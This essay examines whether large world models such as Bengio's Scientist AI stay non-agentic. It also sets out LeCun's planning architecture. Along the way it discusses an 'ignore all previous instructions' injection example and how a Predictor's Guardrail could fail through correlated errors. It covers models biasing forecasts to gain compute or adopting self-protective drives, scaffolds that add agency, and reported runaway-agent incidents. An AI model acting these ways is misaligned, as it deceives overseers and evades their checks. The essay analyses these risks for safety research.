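# Does a powerful world model stay non-agentic?

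## World models, planners and what makes a system an agent

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from a given action. The idea has a long history in psychology, control engineering and robotics. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio now each lead a research programme that aims to build very large world models. LeCun's objective-driven AI combines the model with a procedure that chooses actions. Bengio's Scientist AI omits that procedure and provides only predictions, because Bengio thinks a system without goals of its own would be safer.

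A model that can predict where an action leads can also help someone choose actions. It is therefore an open question whether Bengio's kind of system would stay without goals or whether the people running it could give it some. The answer affects whether safety work should focus on how developers train such models or on who may run them and what other systems they may connect.

### Two forms of world model

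In robotics and control, a world model usually predicts the next state of an environment. It is written as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For a robot arm, s might be the positions of the joints and of a cup on the table, a might be the commands to the motors, and s′ might be the positions a tenth of a second later. An engineer can simulate a whole sequence of events by feeding each prediction back in as the next starting state.

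Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a world model that fills in what the sensors missed and predicts plausible future states, either as the world develops by itself or as a proposed series of actions would change it. The states are abstract summaries of a scene that leave out unpredictable detail, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

The other form takes a sentence and returns a number. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the Predictor, the central model of Scientist AI, as a function Q(y | x) that gives the probability that statement y is true in context x. The paper gives "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as an example of a valid statement. "Red is the best color" is not valid because it makes no determinate claim about the world, but a statement that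 a named person prefers red would be. The probability should approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating a starting distribution on all the training data. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

Q(y | x) has no separate input for an action, but the context x can describe one. If x is "engineers open a sluice at noon" and y is "the town below floods by evening", the Predictor acts as a next-state model for that question. The answer depends on whether x describes something people merely observe or something they bring about. Umbrellas in the street are evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas does not make rain more likely. Bengio and colleagues build their framework on causal models partly so that the Predictor can answer questions about the consequences of actions as well as about evidence.

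### From prediction to action

A world model of either form only predicts. To get from predictions to a choice, a designer needs a cost module, which scores predicted outcomes, and a planner, which searches over possible actions for those with the best score. With C(s) as the cost of being in state s, planning over n steps means finding

a₁, …, aₙ that minimise E[ C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ) ],

where the world model supplies each next state sₜ from p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ), and E stands for the average over the outcomes that the model considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The system usually carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again, a procedure that control engineers call model-predictive control.

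The same forecast can lead a planner to different actions if its cost module changes. Suppose a weather model gives a 30% chance of a storm that would bring 40 units of water to a reservoir and a 70% chance of no rain. The reservoir has room for 20 more units. Each unit that spills over the dam costs 5 in flood damage, and each unit released in advance costs 1 in lost irrigation. Holding the water has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 × 5 = 30. Releasing 20 units costs 20 and leaves room for the whole storm, so the planner opens the sluice. If irrigation water were worth 2 a unit, releasing would cost 40 and the planner would keep the sluice shut.

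The same procedure works with a model that judges statements. The planner writes each candidate plan into x and the desired result into y, and keeps the plan with the highest Q(y | x).

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. In slides for a physics and AI colloquium, LeCun (2022) distinguishes a reactive mode, in which a policy A(s) maps the current state directly to an action, from a planning mode, in which the system first works through the predicted results. A planner that runs again at every step also amounts to a policy, since it gives an action for each situation, but it computes the action each time instead of having learned it.

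### The two programmes

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). The company has raised $1.03 billion but has given no date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He holds that large language models, the text predictors behind today's chatbots, lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world, a position he repeated in Seoul on 12 October 2026 (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) describes "Objective-Driven AI" as a design that learns world models from sensory input, plans actions to fulfil an objective, and is safe by design, without relying on later fine-tuning. AMI Labs likewise presents its models as a way for agentic systems to predict the consequences of their actions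 and plan. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is not worried about human extinction from AI and blames the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents on leaky, badly designed containment.

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes its aim as a system that understands the world and makes statistical predictions about it without the agency to take independent actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) distinguishes a scientist, who tries to understand and predict the world, from an agent, who tries to change it to get what it wants. The organisation has published a formal argument that its training method would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, but the full system does not yet exist. For example,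 Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the step that turns raw text into training statements but give no finished algorithm. Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals because he expects danger sooner than he once did.

### LawZero's three conditions of agency

Agency here means selecting outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, and a system can have more or less of it. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account of its design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and treats each as a matter of degree too.

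Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it in reasoning. LawZero defines a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by favouring one outcome in its environment over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because its search favours wins over losses. A classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities is not, but it would be if its makers counted errors on one class double. By this test, a spam filter tuned to spare genuine mail has a slight preference. Few people would call it an agent, which is a reason to require affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness together.

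Fornasiere and colleagues call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and they argue that removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and very little goal-directedness.

On this account, a planning system adds to a world model the parts that LawZero leaves out. The world model supplies most of the intelligence. The cost module and the planner supply goal-directedness, since the cost module ranks outcomes and the planner acts on the ranking. A tool connection, such as internet access, a robot arm or the motor on a sluice gate, supplies affordances. The reservoir controller has a definite goal, but it can move only one gate and predict little besides rain, so it scores low on agency overall. The same few lines of planning code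 would produce a far more agentic system if they were attached to a model that could predict markets, software and human behaviour and had an internet connection.

### Weights, system and deployment

Whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. The weights are the learned numbers in the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run them apart from the original service. The system is the weights plus the scaffold, which is the ordinary code that calls the model, stores results, runs tools and controls what is released. The deployment is a use of that system by particular people, with particular permissions and some arrangement for handling its outputs.

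*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly divides today's language-model agents into a predictive core that produces text, an orchestration layer that builds the prompts, keeps the memory and decides when to retry or stop, and tools that carry out actions. The same core can behave reliably or erratically depending on the code around it. The paper also points out that this division exists at run time whether developers trained the core by text prediction, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or a mixture. Knowing how the core was trained is therefore not enough to determine what a system containing it will do.

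Scientist AI has this layered structure. Bengio and colleagues surround the Predictor with a scaffold and a Guardrail. The Guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it gives no answer, and withholds the answer when the difference exceeds a set threshold. The complete system thus selects some of its outputs for their predicted consequences, under rules that people can read and audit. This is a modest and deliberate form of agency, so LawZero's term "non-agentic" describes the Predictor better than the complete system.

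People can also act on a system's predictions when it has no connection to tools. If an operator follows every recommendation, the system's output in effect determines what the operator does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* classes Scientist AI as a bounded service, which forecasts, plans or verifies while humans and institutions keep the power to act. It lists persuasion, badly calibrated advice and overreliance among the weak points of such services.

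### What "it is non-agentic" can mean

Calling a model non-agentic can mean that training gave it no goals, that nobody can easily add goals to it, or that its operator will not add them. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can use theory and experiments on the model to address whether training produced goals in its weights. How easily someone could add goals depends on how hard it is to build a planner and on who can query or copy the model. Whether the operator will add them depends on incentives, contracts and law.

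A system meant to be non-agentic could end up with agency in two ways. LawZero uses "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that arises in training without any designer specifying it. "Added agency" is goal-directed behaviour that people create by adding a goal and a planner to a model that had neither.

The reservoir example shows that a world model can have no goals from its training and still be easy to build into a goal-directed system. The weather model learned from records of temperature, pressure and wind, and nothing in that training gave it a goal about rainfall. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whoever is asleep underneath. Yet the reservoir's operator built a goal-directed system around the forecast by adding two prices and comparing two sums. A saboteur who wanted to flood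 the valley could build one as easily with the same weather model, by ignoring the price of irrigation water and counting each spilled unit as a gain of 5. The planner would then hold the water back for an expected gain of 30.

A model may also have goals even if its operator adds no planner. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that language models acquire human drives by imitating human text, and that rewarding them for answers that evaluators like makes the problem worse. If so, a plain chat service could steer its users toward outcomes that nobody chose, even if its operator showed restraint.

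LawZero's formal argument concerns goals that arise in training. Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and they leave deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds outside the scope of their paper. Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated. In a footnote they come closer to claiming that goals are hard to add, saying that the system has no drive to settle its uncertainties by intervening in the world and that a user has no channel through which to instil one. This may well be true for a user who can only type permitted queries into LawZero's interface, but it would not be true for someone with a copy of the weights, who could write a different scaffold.

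## The case that non-agency can be trained into a predictor

Bengio argues that goals enter a model through particular features of its training, so a developer who removes those features can produce a model without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues trace the unwanted goals of today's language models to imitation and reward. A model that imitates human text can respond to a prompt by writing as someone who would lie or protect himself. Rewarding approved answers favours outputs for their effect on the reader.

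A predictor also has less room for goals than an agent, because only one probability follows from its data and starting assumptions, while an agent can choose among many actions. Bengio and colleagues add that more computing power should bring a predictor closer to that probability, so safety would improve with scale. They expect the opposite from systems that maximise reward, because more capable systems find more ways to collect the reward without doing what their designers wanted.

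A model that perfectly predicts what people write will also predict their lies. Telling it to make only true statements does not solve the problem, because some people given that instruction still lie or make mistakes, and the model would reproduce those lies and mistakes. LawZero therefore changes both the data and the training signal.

### Contextualization

Before the Predictor learns from any text, an automated process that LawZero calls contextualization rewrites the text as two kinds of records. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven result. A communication act states that a named source said something at a certain place and time, and leaves open whether it was true. Doubtful cases count as communication acts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a factual observation,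 and a forecast that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035 as an example of a communication act.

Suppose a dam inspector writes, "The spillway is sound." An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like this in similar contexts. The Predictor instead receives "The inspector wrote on 3 May that the spillway is sound", which is true even if the spillway has a crack. Likewise, a threat in a crime novel becomes a record that the novelist wrote it. Training rewards the Predictor for explaining such a record, not for continuing the threat.

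LawZero also expects contextualization to make the system harder to hijack. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor receives only a statement that someone wrote them. LawZero concedes that someone could still corrupt the training data on a large scale or attack the rewriting process.

LawZero does not want to start from an existing language model, because the new model would inherit its tendency to imitate. It would accept that shortcut in experiments. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also proposed starting from an existing model for a near-term guardrail, and reserved training from scratch for their long-term design.

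Someone has to decide which statements count as settled facts. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, but in its technical argument it treats published scientific theories as claims for the Predictor to evaluate. A claim wrongly judged to be settled would enter the training data as a fact. LawZero's remedy is to check data quality and have the system withhold answers when uncertainty is high.

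### Latent statements

Most human text would enter the data as communication acts, which record who said what. A model that learned only from those records could become very good at predicting who says what but remain poor at judging what is true. LawZero addresses this with latent statements, which help explain the data but whose truth the data never give directly.

A second trained model, the Explainer, generates these statements. Whenever a record contains someone's assertion that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. For the inspector's report, it might also generate "the inspector never visited the site". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the statements explain the record.

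An inspector's report, a log of water levels and an invoice for repairs may all bear on whether a dam's spillway is sound. One fact about the spillway can explain all three, whereas modeling each author's habits requires a separate explanation for each document. LawZero assumes that training will usually favor factual explanations because they are more compact, and it presents this as a premise that experiments should test.

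A user can then query the Predictor about the same matter in two ways. "The spillway is sound" is a claim about the dam, while "an inspector would write that the spillway is sound" is a claim about inspectors. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says the query about what a person would write returns much the same answer as a language model would. The factual query should return the Predictor's own estimate, unaffected by an inspector's reasons for distorting the truth.

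The Predictor therefore keeps its knowledge of how people behave. LawZero claims that contextualized data retain all the information needed for ordinary next-word prediction, so a good Predictor could forecast a swindler's next email. Training should remove only the tendency to behave like the swindler when the question is about something else.

When an audience member at the same talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that latent statements could drift away from what their words mean to people. He thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and suggested comparing the Predictor's usage with a normal language model's. LawZero also concedes that the network may hold information it never expresses in any statement. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally "eliciting latent knowledge", and LawZero claims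 only a partial solution.

### The Bayesian posterior as the target

The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is a fixed set of n contextualized records and P₀ is the starting distribution, or prior. The prior gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. LawZero requires a training loss that equals zero only when the Predictor's answers match Pₙ on every query.

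The posterior averages over all theories that remain plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories of the dam fit the records. The chance of a flood is 1% under the first, which has a weight of 0.6, and 50% under the second, which has a weight of 0.4. The posterior chance is then 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206, or about 21%. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training often lets a model settle on a single theory. Such a model might report 1%, and a guardrail that relied on this figure would let engineers raise the water level.

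Computing the posterior involves no preference about the future. A theory gains weight because it explains the records, not because publishing its predictions would have welcome effects. The exact posterior therefore has no goal in LawZero's sense. No computer can calculate it over so many theories, so the Predictor will only approximate it. LawZero assumes that the approximation becomes accurate on the queries people actually ask as training continues.

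If that assumption holds, Bengio argues, users can trust the Predictor's confident answers but should infer less from its uncertain ones, because it might return "unknown" for something it could have deduced. Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so he proposes asking whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95, a question that has a definite answer even when the event is uncertain.

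The Predictor's lack of memory between queries, which LawZero calls statelessness, also makes it harder for the Predictor to maintain a goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs some persistent state to keep track of its goal. Statelessness stops a Predictor from writing down a plan during one query and resuming it in the next. However, the same weights answer every query, so a bias in the weights would persist without memory, and a scaffold can supply a history of earlier queries as context. LawZero treats statelessness as an extra protection and bases its main argument for non-agency on the training signal.

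### Consequence-invariance

Consequence-invariance requires that no training signal depend on what a model's deployed outputs cause. This applies to the loss, the rule that updates the weights, and the choice among saved versions of the model. LawZero illustrates the danger of violating this requirement with the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then makes the prediction come true by playing badly.

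Suppose a laboratory has two versions of a flood predictor, one accurate and one that slightly exaggerates the danger. Towns that use the exaggerating version buy more river sensors, which makes later floods easier to predict. If the laboratory kept whichever version had the lower error over the following year, it might select the exaggerating one because of its influence on the towns. Under LawZero's rule, the laboratory could compare the versions only on records collected before training. It could still include the year's events as ordinary observations in the training data for a later model.

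Bengio extends the prohibition to effects that a model merely anticipates. A model trained to reduce its future errors could do better by biasing its predictions so that engineers gave it more computing power. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely a flood is if the system publishes a warning that gives a 20% chance. LawZero distinguishes training a model to forecast such effects from selecting a model because it produces them.

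LawZero also gives a mathematical version, based on exchanges of future events that leave the past unchanged and preserve every prior probability. A consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same answers after any such exchange. For example, a marker might move left or right along a line at random, with odds that depend slightly on the published forecast. Exchanging left and right gives a mirror image of the same situation. A rule that pushes the marker toward +5 from both sides would become one that pushes it toward −5, so no consequence-invariant Predictor can follow it.

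The example also shows a gap in the condition, which allows a rule that pushes the marker toward zero because mirroring leaves that rule unchanged. LawZero acknowledges this and adds that how strong the protection is depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the query language can express them. An exchange also cannot change anything that the past already determines.

A partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors and will almost certainly violate the condition, so LawZero requires the training process to be invariant, not every Predictor produced along the way. LawZero admits that outsiders would struggle to verify even this from the system's behaviour, and it has not fully worked out how the mathematical condition relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

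### The safety theorem

No real training run reaches the exact posterior, so LawZero needs to know how likely training is to produce an imperfect Predictor that is also dangerous. Its definition of danger takes the Guardrail into account. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. To cause harm this way, a Predictor would have to greatly underestimate the risk of releasing its answer.

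LawZero calls a Predictor dangerous if, running behind its own Guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen threshold. The comparison is with a system that never answers, and the exact posterior supplies the probabilities. Log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), so a rise in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7. The theorem then states that, at every step of training,

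probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define R_shell, LawZero sorts all the Predictors that random initialization could produce into narrow bands by training loss. Some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band.

After training, the dangerous fraction in any band is at most C_bad times its original value, which was at most R_shell. The fraction in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of danger is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell.

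An example with invented numbers shows how much C_bad matters. Suppose R_shell is 10⁻¹², so that at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band at the start. If C_bad is 10³, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁹. If C_bad is 10¹¹, with the same R_shell, the bound rises to 0.1. At 10¹² it reaches 1 and gives no information.

LawZero expects C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training never directly rewards the dangerous pattern. It acknowledges that researchers cannot compute C_bad or R_shell directly in practice. They could search a loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because checking a rate of one in a trillion by simple sampling would take trillions of networks. Randomly initialized networks also predict badly, so almost none of them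 would fall in the low-loss bands where a trained Predictor should end up. LawZero suggests that methods from statistical physics might help estimate what those bands contain.

LawZero offers a weaker result for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same Guardrail. For the system to be safe, the posterior's answers must still be safe in combination, because the Guardrail checks releases one at a time. A thousand releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk could together add too much.

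### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

Bengio uses the game of Go to explain why Predictors that pursue a harmful goal should be rare. Suppose that only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn and that a player must find a good move about a hundred times. A player who moved at random would succeed with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio measures agency by the logarithm of such a number, here about 664 bits. The more coordination a harmful goal requires, the smaller the share of possible Predictors that would pursue it.

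LawZero makes a similar calculation for a Guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to a hundred users might require a hundred wrong safety judgments for each of them. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and all the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. LawZero says the number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

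The independence assumption makes an enormous difference. Suppose a harmful plan has forty steps that the Guardrail ought to block, and a random Predictor wrongly judges each one safe with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all forty wrong is 0.1⁴⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. But one network produces all forty judgments from the same weights. It could have an internal feature that lowers the estimated risk when there are signs of a licensed laboratory. If every step looked like routine laboratory work, that feature could make all forty judgments wrong. If one Predictor in a thousand had a feature that did this, the chance of all forty errors would be at least 10⁻³.

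Training could produce such a feature without rewarding harm. Most requests from licensed laboratories are innocent, so a feature that recognizes them would improve many ordinary predictions.

LawZero's technical appendix replaces independence with an argument about geometry. For Predictors in one loss band, it bounds the dangerous fraction by

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

Here d is the number of ways Predictors in the band can vary, which is roughly the number of possible queries. Ψ measures how strongly each of these dimensions counts against a harmful pattern, and N is the number of such patterns. K₀ measures how far random initialization favours harmful patterns compared with a neutral distribution. K measures how far training can concentrate on harmful patterns through properties that affect the optimizer, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss.

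LawZero argues that d is so large that dΨ should outweigh the other terms. If dΨ were 1,000 and the other terms added up to 100, the bound would be exp(−900), or about 10⁻³⁹¹. If dΨ were 110, the bound would be exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If dΨ were 100 or less, the bound would exclude nothing. These numbers are invented, and LawZero does not estimate the terms for any real model.

The laboratory feature could weaken the bound in two ways. First, many Predictors might have the feature with hardly any change in their loss, which would make the harmful pattern common within the band. LawZero concedes that Ψ "can collapse" in such a case. Second, training might strengthen the feature because it helps with other predictions, which would raise K. LawZero expects K to depend on the number of coordinated errors a harm requires, not on the vastly larger number d, but has not proved this.

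A further defence is that false safety judgments increase the training loss. LawZero requires training to give some minimum weight to the queries that a Guardrail would use. Forty errors could nevertheless increase the loss very little. Suppose these queries receive 1% of the training weight, spread evenly over a million of them, and the Predictor reports a 0.1% risk where the posterior gives 20%. Under the usual logarithmic loss, each error adds about 0.88 to the expected loss on its query. Forty of them add 0.01 × 40/1,000,000 × 0.88, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, to the average loss.

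A feature that distorted the answer to every query about laboratories would raise the loss far more, and training would be likely to correct it. If a feature affected only the forty steps of one plan, it would barely raise the loss, but a network would be unlikely to acquire it by accident. LawZero's argument works well against both extremes, but it is less convincing for a feature that is broad enough to arise naturally and narrow enough to have little effect on the loss. A hidden optimizer inside the network would be a more elaborate source of correlated errors, and LawZero relies on the same claims about rarity to exclude it.

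The theorem is sound as mathematics, but its use as a safety guarantee depends on several unproven premises. The most important are that dangerous Predictors are rare in every band and that training does not make them much more common. LawZero also assumes that latent statements keep their ordinary meaning and that the Guardrail's definition of harm is adequate. When LawZero released the argument in July 2026, the experiments to test these assumptions were still proposals. One would compare the Predictor's answers to factual and reported versions of the same claim, along with paraphrases and translations. Another would test whether the gradients of Predictors with similar losses reveal which ones have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous pattern.

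### What the guarantee leaves out

LawZero states that the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, agentic scaffolds, isolated honest mistakes, hostile queries, deliberate manipulation of the prior or the training data, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. The accuracy results apply in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and LawZero has not worked out the corrections for finite amounts.

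The exclusion of agentic scaffolds matters most for whether non-agency can last. A scaffold can call an untrusted agent as well as the Predictor, and LawZero accepts that the combined system may then be agentic even though the Predictor is not. LawZero requires its own scaffolds to follow rules that people can audit, but the theorem does not ensure that other developers' scaffolds will.

The guarantee also stops applying if someone changes the training, because the theorem only bounds the chance that LawZero's procedure produces a dangerous Predictor. LawZero notes that training a Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that consequence-invariance removes. Someone with a copy of the weights could later retrain the model for reward in this way.

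### From non-agentic AI to controlled agency

In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI as non-agentic, trustworthy and "safe by design". They presented it as an alternative to building general-purpose agents, with three main uses: helping scientists, acting as a guardrail for agents that other people built, and supporting research on safer superintelligence. They acknowledged that users could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and feeding back the results. They proposed addressing this with guardrails, security measures and law.

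The idea that safe agents might follow was present from the start. The forum post announcing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* said the system "aims to be the foundation for safe superintelligence". In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) also suggested that the work might lead to safe agents. The later change was therefore more a shift of emphasis than a reversal.

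By November 2025 Bengio was calling the Predictor a building block for safe agents and saying that the problem was "uncontrolled agency". His 2026 invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR was titled *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, although its abstract still describes the systems as non-agentic. In July 2026 LawZero called the Predictor a foundation for safer AI and said its current research included agentic extensions.

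This narrower claim is easier to defend because it concerns only the Predictor, not the system around it. But it no longer suggests that a system containing a non-agentic model will itself stay non-agentic. In November 2025, an audience member asked Bengio whether a model that predicts agents well would itself be capable of agency. He replied that a scaffold could make it an agent by querying the model about what an agent would do to reach a goal. He said people who did not want this could keep to factual questions or avoid asking about agents' actions.

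## The case that a world model is for planning

Bengio would restrict a scaffold that turns predictions into actions. LeCun would build that step in from the start and put the system's goals and limits there. Columbia Engineering reported him as saying that people can reason and plan because they can predict where their actions will lead.

LeCun publicly disagreed with Bengio in February 2026, after Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply, in which he doubted that any system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training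 text. He recommended doing "the exact opposite" of what Bengio proposed, by giving systems goals and designing them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within safety limits.

Bengio and LeCun therefore both blame imitation, Bengio because he thinks it can give a model goals nobody chose, and LeCun because he thinks it leaves the model without any goal a designer can rely on.

LeCun's claim about usefulness needs some interpretation, because the Predictor does have a training objective, which is to match the Bayesian posterior. Bengio accepts that objective but objects to preferences about what happens in the world. Yet a forecast is useful mainly to people who have such preferences and will act on it. On the strongest reading of LeCun's position, goals will guide the use of a world model whether or not the machine contains them, and engineers can inspect and test a goal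 more easily in a cost module than in an operator's head.

### The parts of the architecture

LeCun set out his design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) summarises it as a group of connected modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. An actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

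At a dam, perception would estimate the water level from gauge readings and camera images. The actor, which is the planner in the terms used so far, would propose a schedule of releases, and the world model would predict the level after each one. The actor would then revise the schedule to lower the predicted cost.

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training doesn't change it, and Dawid and LeCun compare it to basic needs such as pain and hunger. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. A dam controller that looks only a day ahead would predict no harm from emptying the reservoir in June. A critic trained on earlier years could add a cost for low water in June because shortages tended to follow in August.

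The world model in this design learns without any particular goal. Dawid and LeCun want its representation not to depend on the task, and propose to train it mainly by self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts hidden parts of its data from the visible parts. They estimate that this method supplies millions of bits of information per training sample, compared with a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning. Most of the system's knowledge would therefore come from prediction, and a designer could reuse that knowledge for many tasks by changing the cost functions. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, learned mostly from video before researchers used it to plan the movements of robot arms.

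### Finding an action by minimising cost

Suppose a reservoir stands at 60 units, the world model predicts an inflow of 10, and the operator wants a level of 50. If the dam releases a units, the predicted level is 70 − a. The cost module adds the square of the distance from the target to the square of the release, because large releases waste water:

C(a) = (20 − a)² + a².

Releasing nothing costs 400. To improve on that, the planner calculates how a small change in the release, a, affects the cost. One more unit of release lowers the predicted level by one, and at this point each unit of level adds about 40 to the cost, so the planner should release more. If it changes a by a tenth of the slope each time, it tries 4 (cost 272) and then 6.4 (cost about 226) without releasing any water from the dam, and approaches the minimum of 200 at a = 10.

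A planner can use slopes in this way because every module is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change in the module's input changes its output. The planner can use the same calculation to adjust hundreds of actions at once through a long chain of predicted states. When the choices are discrete, such as moves in a board game, the planner can use tree search instead.

Dawid and LeCun compare the procedure to model-predictive control, but with a learned world model. They contrast it with reinforcement learning, where a system usually has to try an action to find out how bad the result is. That is practical in chess, where a program can play millions of games to find out which moves lose, but not in driving, where it would have to crash a car thousands of times.

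In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that a pure language model does no search of this kind. He accepts that some newer systems do search, by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to pick the best. His own design would search over predicted states of the world.

### Turning plans into habits

Planning takes time, and a robot about to drop a glass cannot spend long on it. LeCun's 2022 paper therefore proposes training a policy on the planner's results. The system plans in many situations, records the action a* it chose in each state s, and adjusts the policy A(s) to bring its output closer to a*. Once the policy is accurate, it can produce the action in a single step. LeCun compares this to a person who has to think through a new skill at first and later performs it without thinking.

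In the reservoir example, if the predicted inflow stays at 10, the best release from a level of s is (s − 40)/2. A network that learned this rule would give a release of 10 at a level of 60 and 4 at a level of 48, and would no longer need the world model or the cost module.

This matters for safety because a compiled policy can still reflect old costs after they change. If the operator assigned a higher cost to wasted water, the planner would release less water starting with its next decision, while the policy would follow the old rule until someone retrained it. The 2022 paper also suggests using the policy's answer as a starting point for planning. This saves time and still applies the current costs, so the safety claim is stronger for a system that always plans this way than for one that acts on the policy alone.

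### The claim of safety by construction

LeCun claims that a system which can act only by minimising explicit costs will stay within any limits that designers include among those costs. He calls these limits guardrails. AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among its four aims and says that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails".

In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun contrasts this with fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to make language models behave well. In a conversation with Manyika, he argues that developers can train a model on common questions, but there is always a long tail of questions outside the training set, which the model may answer with nonsense. LeCun makes this point about competence, but it applies equally to safety training. The planner calculates a guardrail cost for every plan it considers, including plans for situations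 that nobody foresaw, so the guardrail does not depend on examples of good behaviour in the same way.

A planner may still violate a guardrail that is written as a penalty. Suppose that releases above 6 units flood a campsite below the dam, and the designer adds a penalty of 10 × (a − 6)² for anything over 6. The best release is now about 6.67, so the planner floods the campsite a little because the benefit outweighs the penalty. With a multiplier of 1,000, the best release falls to about 6.008. Only a hard constraint, which excludes every release above 6, gives exactly 6. In his February statement, LeCun refers to guardrail "constraints" that the system must obey, which suggests he means hard constraints.

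However, hard limits can conflict. If the dam would burst unless it released 8 units, a ban on releasing more than 6 would rule out the least harmful option. The designer has to decide in advance which limit to relax.

Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. He took a similar view of the summer's incidents with AI agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He also said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

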